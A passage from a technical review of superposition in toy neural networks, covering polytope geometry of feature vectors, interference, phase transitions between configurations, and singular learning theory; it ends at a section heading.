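The general theorem comes from work on packing points on a sphere. Musin (2020) gives its history in *Majorization and minimal energy on spheres*. Davenport and Hajós in 1951, and Rankin independently in 1955, proved that if a sphere in m dimensions contains at least m + 2 points, at least two of them are at most 90 degrees apart. Kuperberg showed in 2007 that if there are m + g points, with g between 2 and m, and every two are at least 90 degrees apart, the space splits into g mutually orthogonal subspaces,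 and each subspace of d dimensions contains d + 1 of the points.

*Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (Cox, King et al., 2020) gives a short proof of a closely related version, for m + g unit vectors that span m dimensions and have no positive inner products.

1. Let G be their Gram matrix and let A = I − G. The diagonal entries of A are zero, and the others are −Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so A has no negative entries.
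2. Divide the vectors into the connected components of their interference graph. Vectors in different components are orthogonal, so A has one block for each component and zeros elsewhere.
3. A Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1. A linear relation among the vectors is a list of weights z with Gz = 0, which means that Az = z. Such a z is an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue that A can have.
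4. The Perron–Frobenius theorem concerns matrices without negative entries whose graph is connected. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix has only one eigenvector, up to scaling, and all its entries are positive. Each component therefore has at most one linear relation among its vectors, and the weights in that relation are all positive.
5. There are m + g vectors in m dimensions, so they satisfy exactly g independent relations. Exactly g components must have one relation each, and each of these has one more vector than it has dimensions. The vectors in any remaining components are linearly independent.

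Removing one corner from an octahedron leaves five vectors, which form two digons and a remainder, a single vector with a dimension to itself. Kuperberg's version groups this vector with one of the digons, as three vectors in a plane.

### What this means for the toy model

Neither Cox and colleagues nor Musin discusses neural networks, but the theorem can be applied to them. We again assume that the stored vectors have length 1 and the bias is zero. For a fixed number of stored features p, the lowest possible L₁ is (n − p)/3, and the network reaches it only if no two stored vectors have a positive inner product. If p is also at least m + 2, the theorem implies that the features must split into orthogonal groups.

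It also explains why the groups are small. The number of groups with a spare vector equals the number of stored features minus the number of dimensions, g = p − m. A single simplex that fills all 30 dimensions has only 31 corners, so storing 40 features without positive interference requires ten groups, which average three dimensions each if there is no remainder. Storing 45 features requires 15 groups with an average of two dimensions, and storing 60 requires 30 groups with one dimension each.

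Every group takes up at least one dimension, so g cannot exceed m. At most 2m features can therefore avoid positive interference, and the only way to store exactly 2m is as m digons. This helps explain the long plateau at D* = 1/2. As the data become sparser, a network with 30 dimensions can add features without any interference in L₁ until it has 60. A 61st feature must cause positive interference.

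The three smallest regular simplices give the familiar values 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Irregular groups can give other values, but no group of either kind gives a value below 1/2. To see this, take a unit feature vector u and let cⱼ = −u·Wⱼ for each other feature, so that no cⱼ is negative. Let v = Σ cⱼWⱼ. The vectors Wⱼ have no positive inner products with one another, so ‖v‖² is at most Σ cⱼ². Since u is a unit vector, −u·v = Σ cⱼ² is at most ‖v‖. Therefore Σ cⱼ² is at most its own square root, and so at most 1. The denominator of the feature's dimensionality, 1 + Σ cⱼ², is then at most 2, so D is at least 1/2.

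Among features of equal length, a dimensionality below 1/2 thus indicates positive interference somewhere in the network. The pentagon, at 2/5, and the square antiprism, at 3/8, are both examples.

The theorem allows simplices of any dimension, so it does not explain why no cluster appears at 4/5. It also allows irregular simplices. For example, a triangle with angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees between its vectors has the same L₁ as an equilateral one. Musin proves that, among arrangements with no positive inner products, regular simplices minimise the energy if the energy is a strictly convex and decreasing function of squared distance. Electrostatic energy satisfies this condition, but the next term of the network's loss does not, because it increases as two vectors point further apart.

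### Five features in three dimensions

The table compares four ways to place five unit vectors in three dimensions, to show how much the treatment of signs matters. The second column gives the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix, which a quadratic penalty would measure. The third gives the total squared error when each feature in turn is active alone with value t and there is no bias.

| Arrangement | Sum of squared inner products | Error from positive interference |
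|---|---|---|
| Triangular bipyramid | 8.5 | 0 |
| Octahedron with one corner missing | 9 | 0 |
| Square pyramid, base at height −0.41 | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 | 0.22t² |
| Five ribs of an umbrella | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 | 2.9t² |

The bipyramid's total is 3 × 3/2 for the triangle plus 2 × 2 for the digon, or 17/2. The smallest possible total for five unit vectors in three dimensions is 5²/3 = 25/3, which only a tight frame reaches. One such frame is a square pyramid with one vector pointing straight up and four pointing to the corners of a square below the origin, where the vectors to neighbouring corners have an inner product of 1/6.

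A quadratic penalty is therefore only 2 per cent lower for an even spread than for the bipyramid, but the one-active-feature loss is lower for the bipyramid. No arrangement minimises both, because five unit vectors with no positive inner products must consist of a digon and three vectors in the plane perpendicular to it, and their quadratic penalty is never below 8.5.

Gradient descent on the quadratic penalty would not get stuck at the bipyramid either. Mixon and colleagues show that the penalty is stationary exactly when every vector is an eigenvector of the frame operator. The bipyramid meets this condition, which is also the one that makes the dimensionalities add up to the rank. They also prove the Benedetto–Fickus theorem, that every local minimum of this penalty is a global minimum. When there are at least as many vectors as dimensions, the global minima are the tight frames of unit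 vectors. The bipyramid is not a tight frame, so it is a saddle point, and a small disturbance lets gradient descent move away from it.

With the ReLU, moving a pole of the bipyramid off its axis brings the pole closer to at least one corner of the triangle and creates positive interference, so the digon stays at right angles to the triangle. Shi and colleagues note a similar contrast between the ReLU model's small polytopes and the single large block in Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model.

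### Forty-five features in thirty dimensions

The one-active-feature loss, L₁, favours splitting, but different ways to split often give the same loss. For example, 45 features in 30 dimensions need 15 groups that each have one more vector than dimensions. These could be 15 triangles; five tetrahedra, five triangles and five digons; or 15 digons, with the other 15 features getting a dimension each. L₁ is the same in all three cases.

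Inputs with two active features break the tie. Suppose two features have an inner product of −c and are active with values x and y. The first output is x − cy before the ReLU, so it falls short of x by cy or x, whichever is smaller. The second output falls short of y in the same way. The pair's total squared error, averaged over x and y, is c²(2 − c)/3. The other stored features receive only negative or zero interference, so their outputs remain correct.

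This error is 1/3 for the pair in a digon, 1/8 for each of the three pairs in a triangle, and about 0.062 for each of the six pairs in a tetrahedron. The total over all pairs is 0.333 for a digon, 0.375 for a triangle and 0.370 for a tetrahedron. The next table applies these values to the 45 features.

| Arrangement | Sum of squared inner products | Two-active-feature error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 triangles | 67.5 | 5.63 |
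| 5 tetrahedra, 5 triangles, 5 digons | 69.2 | 5.39 |
| 15 digons, 15 dedicated dimensions | 75 | 5.00 |

The two measures rank the arrangements in opposite orders. A quadratic penalty is lowest for the triangles, while the two-active-feature error is lowest for the digons and dedicated dimensions. This error alone does not account for the scatter plot of Elhage and colleagues, which has a line at 2/3 and none at 1. If it were the only factor, networks with 45 features would have no triangles, and their dimensionalities would lie at 1/2 and 1.

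This is probably because triangles appear when the data are not very sparse. Empty inputs are then less common, so a positive bias adds less to the loss, and it helps make up for the shortfall when several features are active. The table below gives the expected loss for three features in two dimensions, with stored vectors of length 1 and the best bias for each arrangement.

| Sparsity S | One feature dropped | Digon and dedicated dimension | Triangle |
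|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 |

The triangle has the lowest loss at S = 0.4, but from about S = 0.5 the digon with a dedicated dimension has a lower loss. This agrees with the position of the triangles between the plateaus at D* = 1 and D* = 1/2. Real networks can also change the lengths of their vectors, so the crossing point may differ.

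A result by Ivanitskiy and colleagues also suggests that larger simplices suit denser data. They consider features that are either on or off, and ask when some bias lets the network identify the active features correctly on every input with up to k of them. Such a bias exists exactly when, for each feature, the sum of its k largest positive inner products with other features and the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones is less than the squared length of its vector.

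A digon passes this test only for k = 1, because its two features cancel completely when both are active. A triangle passes for k = 2, since 1/2 is less than 1, and a tetrahedron passes for k = 3. The pentagon and the square antiprism pass only for k = 1.

### More than two features per dimension

Once the data are sparse enough, networks store more than 2m features, with some positive interference. An extra feature is worth storing if it reduces the loss by more than its interference adds. In L₁, storing a feature reduces the loss by 1/3. We can therefore score a shape by taking the number of features it stores, subtracting the loss from positive interference in units of 1/3, and dividing the result by the number of dimensions.

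| Shape | Net gain per dimension, no bias | Net gain per dimension, best bias and length |
|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 2.02 | 2.38 |
| Square antiprism with h² = 1/3 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

With no bias, the three shapes are almost equal. A pentagon stores five features, but interference offsets the equivalent of 0.95 of a feature. That leaves 4.05, barely more than the four that two digons would store in the same plane.

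Networks learn a slight negative bias for pentagons, which reduces the error on a single active feature. If L₁ were the whole loss, the pentagon's best bias would be about −0.28, with vectors of length 1.17, and this error would be about a quarter of its value without a bias. Some error remains because the bias also sets weak but genuine signals to zero.

For on-or-off features, the negative bias can remove the interference entirely. Under the criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a pentagon of unit vectors needs a bias of −0.31 or lower to silence an inactive feature when its neighbour is on. The bias must also stay above −1, or it would silence the active feature too. Within this range, the bias still makes the active feature's output too small, but the network can correct this by scaling up the weights and the bias together.

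The order in the last column matches the order in which the shapes seem to appear as the data become sparser, from digons to pentagons to antiprisms. However, the calculation does not predict where the sequence ends. It gives about 2.57 for a hexagon, slightly more than for the antiprism, yet no cluster appears at 1/3, the hexagon's dimensionality. L₁ omits inputs with two active features and competition from other arrangements in three or more dimensions, both of which disfavour crowded shapes.

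### Many weak interferences or a few strong ones

Jermyn gives a different reason for splitting, which does not depend on the sign of the interference. Suppose the loss is a sum of ℓ(cos θ) over pairs of features, where θ is the angle between the two feature vectors. Orthogonal pairs contribute nothing, and the contribution grows with the overlap.

Now divide m dimensions into g orthogonal subspaces, each with an equal share of the p features. Only pairs in the same subspace interfere, and there are about p²/(2g) of these. If a typical cosine within a subspace is ε, the loss is roughly

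L ≈ p²ℓ(ε)/(2g).

With more subspaces, fewer pairs of vectors interfere. But each subspace has fewer dimensions in which to spread its vectors out, so ε increases and the remaining interferences are stronger.

How steeply ℓ rises determines whether one large space or many small subspaces is better. If ℓ(ε) is proportional to εᵅ, the loss depends mainly on the largest overlaps when α is large, which favours one large space. When α is small, it depends mainly on how many pairs overlap at all, which favours many small subspaces.

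To relate ε to g, Jermyn uses a bound based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about fitting many nearly orthogonal vectors into a space. It says that q vectors fit into D dimensions with cosines no larger than ε if

ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln q / D.

Jermyn's first version left out the cubic term and used a formula to find the best number of subspaces. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, pointed out that the formula gave more subspaces for larger α, while Jermyn's explanation implied fewer. Jermyn traced the problem to the missing term, which matters when ε is close to 1. He struck out the formula and solved the corrected problem numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions.

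The corrected results support his explanation. For values of α up to 2, the loss is lowest at an intermediate number of subspaces, and that number falls as α rises. Slightly above α = 2, the intermediate minimum disappears and a single space gives the lowest loss.

But the subspaces in this calculation are much larger than those in trained networks. The left-hand side of the bound never exceeds 1/6, which limits the example to about 55 subspaces, each with about 180 dimensions and 1,800 features. The best number of subspaces is about 49 at α = 1 and about seven at α = 2. The bound describes large numbers of vectors in large spaces, and it fails for the groups that Elhage and colleagues observed. For three vectors in two dimensions, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality, even though the cosines between the vectors in a triangle have a magnitude of only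 1/2.

The bound is also only approximate in large spaces. At α = 2, where the loss is a quadratic penalty, the sum of the squared inner products is known exactly. It is p²/m for any number of subspaces, provided each contains a tight frame with the same ratio of features to dimensions. Fifteen triangles total 67.5, as does a single tight frame of 45 vectors in 30 dimensions. The slight advantage for seven subspaces therefore comes from the bound, not the geometry.

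Jermyn links α to sparsity. In very sparse data, L₁ dominates and a negative bias removes weak interference, so only the strongest overlaps matter and α is effectively large. In dense data, many features interfere at once, so the average overlap matters more. He concludes that subspaces should have more dimensions as the data become sparser. This fits the sequence from digons to pentagons to antiprisms, which have one, two and three dimensions. It does not fit the denser side of the digon plateau, where the groups shrink from tetrahedra and triangles to digons as sparsity increases. The theorem on non-positive inner products correctly predicts this shrinking, because storing more features without positive interference requires more, smaller groups.

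### Orthogonality without a partition

In the comments on Jermyn's post, Neel Nanda illustrated the trade-off with 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions. Dividing them into two groups of 500, each in its own 50 dimensions, makes 250,000 pairs orthogonal, but the vectors within each group have to be closer together. Nanda accepted that a network might benefit from this, but asked why it should need separate subspaces, since some clever arrangement across all the dimensions might give as many orthogonal pairs.

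Jermyn first replied that interference can be exactly zero only in a tegum product. Nanda disagreed and gave his example of eight evenly spaced vectors in a plane. He could also imagine that the best way to fit 2m vectors into m dimensions was with two sets of m orthogonal vectors at some arbitrary angle to each other.

Jermyn agreed that he had been wrong, and compared how many orthogonal pairs the two kinds of arrangement have. With each pair counted twice, a tegum product that splits p features into g equal groups has p²(1 − 1/g) orthogonal pairs, while overlapping sets of m orthogonal vectors have about pm. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, 30 digons have 3,480 pairs and two overlapping sets have about 1,800. He added that some other arrangement might do better still. Nanda replied that he had meant his example only to show that orthogonality does not require a tegum product.

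This exchange leaves out the signs of the inner products. Nanda's eight vectors include neighbours 45 degrees apart, with an inner product of about 0.71. Two overlapping sets of orthogonal vectors also have positive inner products between them, unless each vector in one set is the opposite of a vector in the other and the pairs form digons. If a network has more than m + 1 features and no positive interference, orthogonality does require a partition, by the theorem above.

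For pentagons and antiprisms, Nanda's question remains open. These shapes contain positive interference, so the theorem does not apply to them. The negative bias that makes them worthwhile also weakens the reason to keep them orthogonal to one another. With a bias of −0.28, any inner product up to 0.28 adds nothing to L₁, whether the two features belong to the same pentagon or to different ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the toy model may keep such groups orthogonal because interference from many features at once could greatly increase the loss. That increase would appear in the terms for two or more active features, and neither they nor Jermyn calculates it for pentagons.

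## Sudden jumps between configurations

Comparing losses shows which arrangement suits the data best, but not how a network reaches it or what happens when the data change. In many experiments, the switch from one arrangement to another is abrupt. Researchers use the words "jump" and "phase transition" for three separate events:

| What varies | What changes abruptly | Main example |
|---|---|---|
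| The data, such as the sparsity of one feature | The arrangement with the lowest loss | A pentagon gives way to two digons |
| The training step, within one network | The network's current arrangement | Features swap dimensionalities |
| The number of training examples, for a Bayesian learner | The arrangement with the most probability | A pentagon gives way to a hexagon |

### A pentagon gives way to two digons

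In two dimensions, five equally important features form a regular pentagon when each is active on 5 per cent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues changed how often one of these features was active. The other vectors moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. At first the pentagon only stretched, but once the feature was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two digons.

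The pentagon and the two digons each have a loss that changes gradually with the feature's frequency. The best arrangement is the one with the lower loss, so it switches where the two loss curves cross. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, because the lowest possible loss is continuous at the crossing but its slope jumps, and the best weights change completely.

A rough calculation shows where the curves cross, assuming that only one feature is active at a time and the pentagon stays regular. Let the loss from dropping one of the four ordinary features be 1. With the best bias and vector lengths, the pentagon's loss is about 0.047 for each ordinary feature. If the fifth feature is r times as frequent as the others, the pentagon's total loss is 0.047(4 + r) and the digons' loss is r. These are equal at r ≈ 0.2, when the fifth feature is active on about 1 per cent of inputs. The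 real crossing may differ, because the pentagon can stretch to lower its loss and some inputs have two active features.

Both arrangements still exist on either side of the point where their loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues saw both curves when they plotted the worse solutions from their repeated training runs alongside the best ones. A network can therefore have a pentagon where two digons would give a lower loss, or the reverse.

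The best arrangement can also change gradually. For two features in one dimension, Tom McGrath found a range of conditions in which the best weights move smoothly as sparsity changes. When Guo and colleagues widened the hidden layer of their 10,000-feature networks, the fraction of features stored rose to 1 without a jump, even though the narrower networks had a sharp split between stored and dropped features.

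### Energy-level jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues also tracked each feature's dimensionality during training. They used the uniform setup and picked a run in which the features ended up in digons. Some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places along the way. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and by more at the second.

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls these sudden changes in feature dimensionality "energy level" jumps, after the energy levels of electrons in an atom. The resemblance is loose, because the model allows intermediate dimensionalities and training changes the weights in small steps. A feature that goes from 0 to 1/2 quickly passes through the values in between.

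The limited number of dimensions helps explain the swaps. Once the dimensionalities add up to nearly m, one feature's dimensionality can rise only if others fall. Such an exchange may hardly change the loss, since all the features are equally important. At the first jump, the loss drops only slightly while the dimensionalities change obviously, which shows that a jump can be hard to see in the loss curve.

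This was a single run, chosen as an illustration, and the researchers called their work on training a brief detour. But Wu and Mossing of OpenAI produced similar plots with their own code, so the jumps are not specific to one implementation.

The stages were easier to see in the smaller network that learned an octahedron from two sets of correlated features. Its loss curve showed a distinct stage for each change in geometry. The network first learned a linear solution like principal component analysis, then moved to a better nonlinear one. Different runs took different routes to the final octahedron, presumably depending on which arrangement was nearest when the early stages ended.

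### Two minima for two features

McGrath suggested in his comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* that energy-level jumps might be hops between different minima of the loss. He solved the loss exactly for two features in one dimension, without a bias. His method treats the zeros in the data as spikes of probability and replaces each ReLU with a restriction on the range of integration. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss surface has two minima, not counting copies with both signs reversed. McGrath proposed that larger networks might also have several minima.

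The case of equal importance shows what lies between the two minima. Let W = [a, b], with a and b of the same sign, and write q = 1 − S and R = a² + b². The expected loss is then

L = q[1 + (1 − R)²]/3 − q²ab(2 − R)/2.

Its minimum is at a = b = 1/√2, the "confused feature" solution, where L = q/3 − q²/4. The digon's weights have opposite signs, so any continuous path from this solution to the digon must pass through a point where one weight is zero. There the second term is zero and the loss is at least q/3. The table compares these values, using a digon with weights of exactly 1 and −1.

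| Sparsity S | Confused solution | Lowest point of the ridge | Digon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| 0.6 | 0.093 | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| 0.9 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 | 0.0033 |

At S = 0.9, the confused solution has about nine times the loss of the digon, and the loss at the ridge between them is only 8 per cent higher than at the confused solution. But gradient descent with very small steps only moves downhill, so it cannot cross the ridge. If both weights start small and with the same sign, the network ends up in the confused solution and would need the noise from random training batches, or a large step, to escape.

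This makes McGrath's explanation plausible but incomplete. With more hidden dimensions, a feature vector can rotate to the opposite side without shrinking to zero, so there may be a way around the ridge. A plateau can also occur near a saddle point, where the loss is level but decreases in some directions. Training slows there and then speeds up without crossing a barrier. McGrath also noted that near a phase transition, the best minimum can attract far fewer starting points than a worse one.

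### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen, Lau and colleagues worked out the plateaus for networks with two hidden dimensions in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They used the limit of very sparse data, in which every input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then the one-active-feature loss divided by n, and it has a closed form.

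When no bias is positive, the formula is

L = (1/3n) Σᵢ (eᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fᵢⱼ).

Here eᵢ measures the error in reconstructing feature i. For a stored feature with squared length ℓ = ‖Wᵢ‖² and a bias b between −ℓ and 0,

eᵢ = (1 − ℓ)² − 3(1 − ℓ)b + 3b² + b³/ℓ² + b³/ℓ.

If output i never rises above zero, eᵢ = 1. The term fᵢⱼ measures the false signal that feature j causes in output i. Let g = Wᵢ·Wⱼ. If g + b is positive, the output is positive when feature j exceeds −b/g. Integrating the squared signal from −b/g to 1 gives (g + b)³/(3g), so fᵢⱼ = (g + b)³/g. If g + b is zero or negative, fᵢⱼ = 0.

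A critical point of the loss is a set of weights and biases where the gradient of the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if their vectors have the right length and bias. They call these solutions k-gons, where k is the number of corners. Any features beyond the first k have zero vectors and negative biases. The 4-gon is two digons at right angles, with vectors of length 1 and zero bias.

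For six features, the formula gives the following values for the 5-gon and the 6-gon:

| | 5-gon | 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stored vector | 1.170 | 1.321 |
| Bias | −0.282 | −0.618 |
| Reconstruction error eᵢ per stored feature | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| False signal from each neighbour, fᵢⱼ | 0.0066 | 0.0187 |
| Total for the stored features | 0.237 | 0.867 |
| Total for the dropped feature | 1 | None |
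| Loss L (total divided by 18) | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |

The 6-gon stores each feature about three times less accurately than the 5-gon, but its total loss is lower because it does not drop the sixth feature.

Chen and colleagues found 18 families of critical points for six features. Many are versions of the 4-gon in which some of the four corner features have such negative biases that their outputs are always zero. Others have a small positive bias on a dropped feature. For example, in the 5-gon with a positive bias, the sixth output is always 1/12, the feature's average value, which lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180.

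### Counting the parameters that a polygon fixes

A Bayesian learner's preference among arrangements depends on both the loss and how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Chen and colleagues use singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings behave identically. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which is unrelated to the eigenvalues written with the same letter.

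Suppose the loss rises quadratically in d directions around a solution and stays constant in all the others. The loss then stays within a small amount ε of its minimum as long as the parameters move no more than about √ε in each of the d directions. The volume of acceptable parameter settings is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Each direction that is flat instead of quadratic lowers λ by 1/2.

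With six features and two hidden dimensions, the network has 12 weights and six biases, or 18 parameters.

- **6-gon:** rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, which gives one level direction. The loss rises in the other 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.
- **5-gon:** rotation is again level. In addition, the sixth feature's bias can have any sufficiently negative value, and its vector can point in any direction as long as it is short. These three parameters add three level directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7.
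- **5-gon with a positive bias:** the sixth bias must equal 1/12 and the sixth vector must be zero. Only rotation is level, so λ = 8.5.

Storing the sixth feature therefore raises λ by 1.5, or 0.5 for each parameter that can no longer vary freely. The 5-gon with a positive bias is as complex as the 6-gon but has a higher loss.

This count does not work for the 4-gon. Its neighbouring vectors are orthogonal, so a slight turn makes some interference positive and some negative, which changes the formula for the loss. Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ numerically for most versions of the 4-gon.

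### When the posterior prefers the hexagon

A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a prior probability and updates all of these probabilities on the data to get the posterior distribution, rather than moving from one setting to the next. With few examples, a large region of less accurate settings can hold more of the probability than a small region of more accurate ones. As examples accumulate, accuracy matters more, and most of the probability can shift from the large region to the small one.

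The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. For N training examples, it is approximately

F = N × (average negative log-likelihood) + λ ln N + c.

The second term comes from the volume calculation. With N examples, settings keep a substantial probability only if their loss is within about 1/N of the minimum. The volume of these settings is proportional to N^(−λ), so its negative logarithm contributes λ ln N.

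The likelihood in Chen and colleagues' model is proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²). The average negative log-likelihood is therefore L/2, not L. The 6-gon overtakes the 5-gon when its advantage in accuracy equals its extra cost in complexity:

N × (0.06874 − 0.04819)/2 = 1.5 ln N + Δc.

Chen and colleagues estimate Δc from the prior, a normal distribution that favours small weights. The 6-gon has longer vectors and larger biases, which adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the 5-gon. In their own calculation they leave out the factor of 1/2. The choice makes a large difference to the predicted crossing:

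| | With Δc = 2.75 | With Δc = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1/2 left out | 601 examples | About 445 |
| Factor of 1/2 included | About 1,317 | About 1,010 |

To test the prediction, they sampled weight settings from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which visits settings in proportion to their probability. For each value of N, they generated ten datasets and sorted the sampled networks by the number of corners and positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

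This appears to match the predicted 601, but the likelihood they specify for the sampler includes the factor of 1/2. With that factor, the prediction is about 1,317, roughly twice the observed number. A predicted crossing at 650 would require a Δc of about −3 instead of 2.75.

Terms missing from the constant could account for much of the gap. A direction in which the average negative log-likelihood has curvature h adds ½ ln(h/2π) to the free energy. Around the 6-gon, the relevant curvatures are roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the three extra directions would lower Δc by about 5. This assumes that the other 14 directions contribute equally in both polygons, which is probably not exactly true. The experiment confirms the shift from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but the close agreement on the number of examples is probably a coincidence.

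Results for fewer features support the general theory. With five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as predicted. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated at every dataset size. However, the method is less reliable for small and large datasets. Below about 400 examples, many posterior samples did not clearly belong to any polygon. At 4,000 examples, most of the sampling chains stayed near where they started, so the share of samples at each polygon no longer reflected the posterior.

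### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues then trained networks with six features by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They used 1,000 training examples and started each network near a 4-gon so that it would pass through solutions with high loss. The loss stayed level for long periods and then fell suddenly. The level periods occurred at the losses of the critical points that the team had classified.

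In one run, the network started near a 4-gon in which one corner's output never responded. It then moved to a 4-gon with all four outputs working, and finally to a 5-gon. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop in the loss, so the two curves form "opposing staircases" when plotted together.

In a second experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. These runs also plateaued at the known critical points, and the points with lower loss had higher estimated coefficients.

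These experiments are good evidence that the toy model has distinct solutions and that training can stay near one for a while before moving to another. They do not show that every run goes through a series of jumps. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs that started near a 4-gon had a transition, even though the researchers chose that starting point to encourage transitions.

The stepwise rise in the learning coefficient fits the Bayesian account but is not specific to it. When a network begins to store a feature it had ignored, it must constrain that feature's vector and bias. This reduces the number of free parameters and raises the learning coefficient, whatever process caused the change.

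In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found the same opposing staircases outside the toy model, in an agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the agent's shortfall in reward fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose.

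Both experiments rely on an estimator that samples weights around the current solution. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) note in *Dead-Direction Signatures* that researchers must calibrate it for each task. After calibration, its estimates for a simple linear network averaged 99 per cent of the known value. But for transformers trained to do modular addition, the estimates did not track the network's width, even with nine times as much sampling. Chen and colleagues used one setting throughout and sometimes got negative estimates for the simplest solutions, although the true coefficient cannot be negative. The evidence that the coefficient rises in steps is therefore weaker than the evidence for plateaus in the loss.

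### Whether training follows the posterior

The posterior shifts as the number of examples grows, while a training run uses a fixed dataset and changes with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues propose that every jump between two solutions in training corresponds to a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some sample size. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They checked it by comparing free energies and found such a transition for most of the jumps they had seen. The result was inconclusive for two jumps between versions of the 4-gon, because the predicted transitions came at small sample sizes where the formula is unreliable.

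The hypothesis does not require every transition in the posterior to appear in training, and the clearest one, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never did. The closed-form loss suggests why. In the standard 5-gon, the sixth output never responds, so it provides no gradient for storing the sixth feature. In the 5-gon with a positive bias, the sixth output responds, but a short sixth vector would add about twice as much error through interference as it would remove, so training would have to pass through a region of higher loss to reach the 6-gon.

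Training can also jump to a new solution before the posterior prefers it. Some runs using 1,000 examples moved from the standard 5-gon to the 5-gon with a positive bias, although the sampled posterior gave more probability to the standard 5-gon at that sample size. The free-energy formula puts the crossing between these two solutions at about 1,600 examples without the factor of 1/2, or about 3,500 with it. The jump therefore has a Bayesian counterpart, as the hypothesis requires, but at a larger sample size.

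*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) also finds that training resembles Bayesian learning only under certain conditions. It models the late stages of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. In this model, training settles locally into a modified version of the posterior that depends on which regions it can reach. The barrier around the 5-gon, for example, limits which regions training can reach.

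*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) also notes that training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas the posterior cannot. Its training results agreed with its Bayesian theory after the researchers filtered out the runs that got stuck. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says the strongest version of the link, that training a real network amounts to sampling from the posterior, is likely false. Elliott and colleagues describe the connection between Bayesian transitions and stages of ordinary training as conjectural.

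### Are smooth loss curves made of small jumps?

Large networks usually have smooth loss curves. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these curves consist of many small jumps, as features move between configurations at different times. They pointed to sudden changes that other researchers had found in larger models, such as the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns.

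Many sudden jumps could plausibly add up to a smooth loss curve. If a thousand features each change abruptly at a different time, and each change lowers the loss by a thousandth of the total decrease, the combined curve looks smooth. But gradual learning also produces a smooth curve, so the overall loss is not enough to tell the two apart.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps by breaking the loss down in two ways. They first followed the loss on each example and grouped the examples whose losses changed together. They then divided each example's loss change among directions in weight space, because one example may depend on several skills learned at different times.

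They tested the method on a small language model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the examples by digit position. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary curves had not shown. The method also found interpretable groups in an English language model. These results support the idea that a smooth average loss can hide sudden improvements, but they do not show feature vectors moving from one polytope to another, since a model could learn to carry digits abruptly without any such change.

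*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a sudden change in what models write while their losses stay smooth. In all five training runs, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters within a short period, and several other measures of the text changed at the same time. Here a single large reorganisation does not show up in the loss, which is different from a loss curve made up of many small reorganisations.

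Superposition might make learning less sequential. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that learns to imitate another model. Without superposition, the model learned features one after another, and how fast its loss fell depended on the data. When a narrow layer forced the features into superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time, whatever the data, and training was up to ten times faster. Many small, overlapping jumps could produce this curve, but so could gradual improvement in many features at once. Telling these apart would require tracking individual features through training, as Elhage and colleagues did in their much smaller network.

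## Whether the same fractions appear in other models

The fractions 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 usually disappear when the toy model's task or data changes. Researchers have calculated dimensionality in two close variants of the model, but nobody has reported clusters at these fractions in a language model.

### A network that squares its hidden numbers

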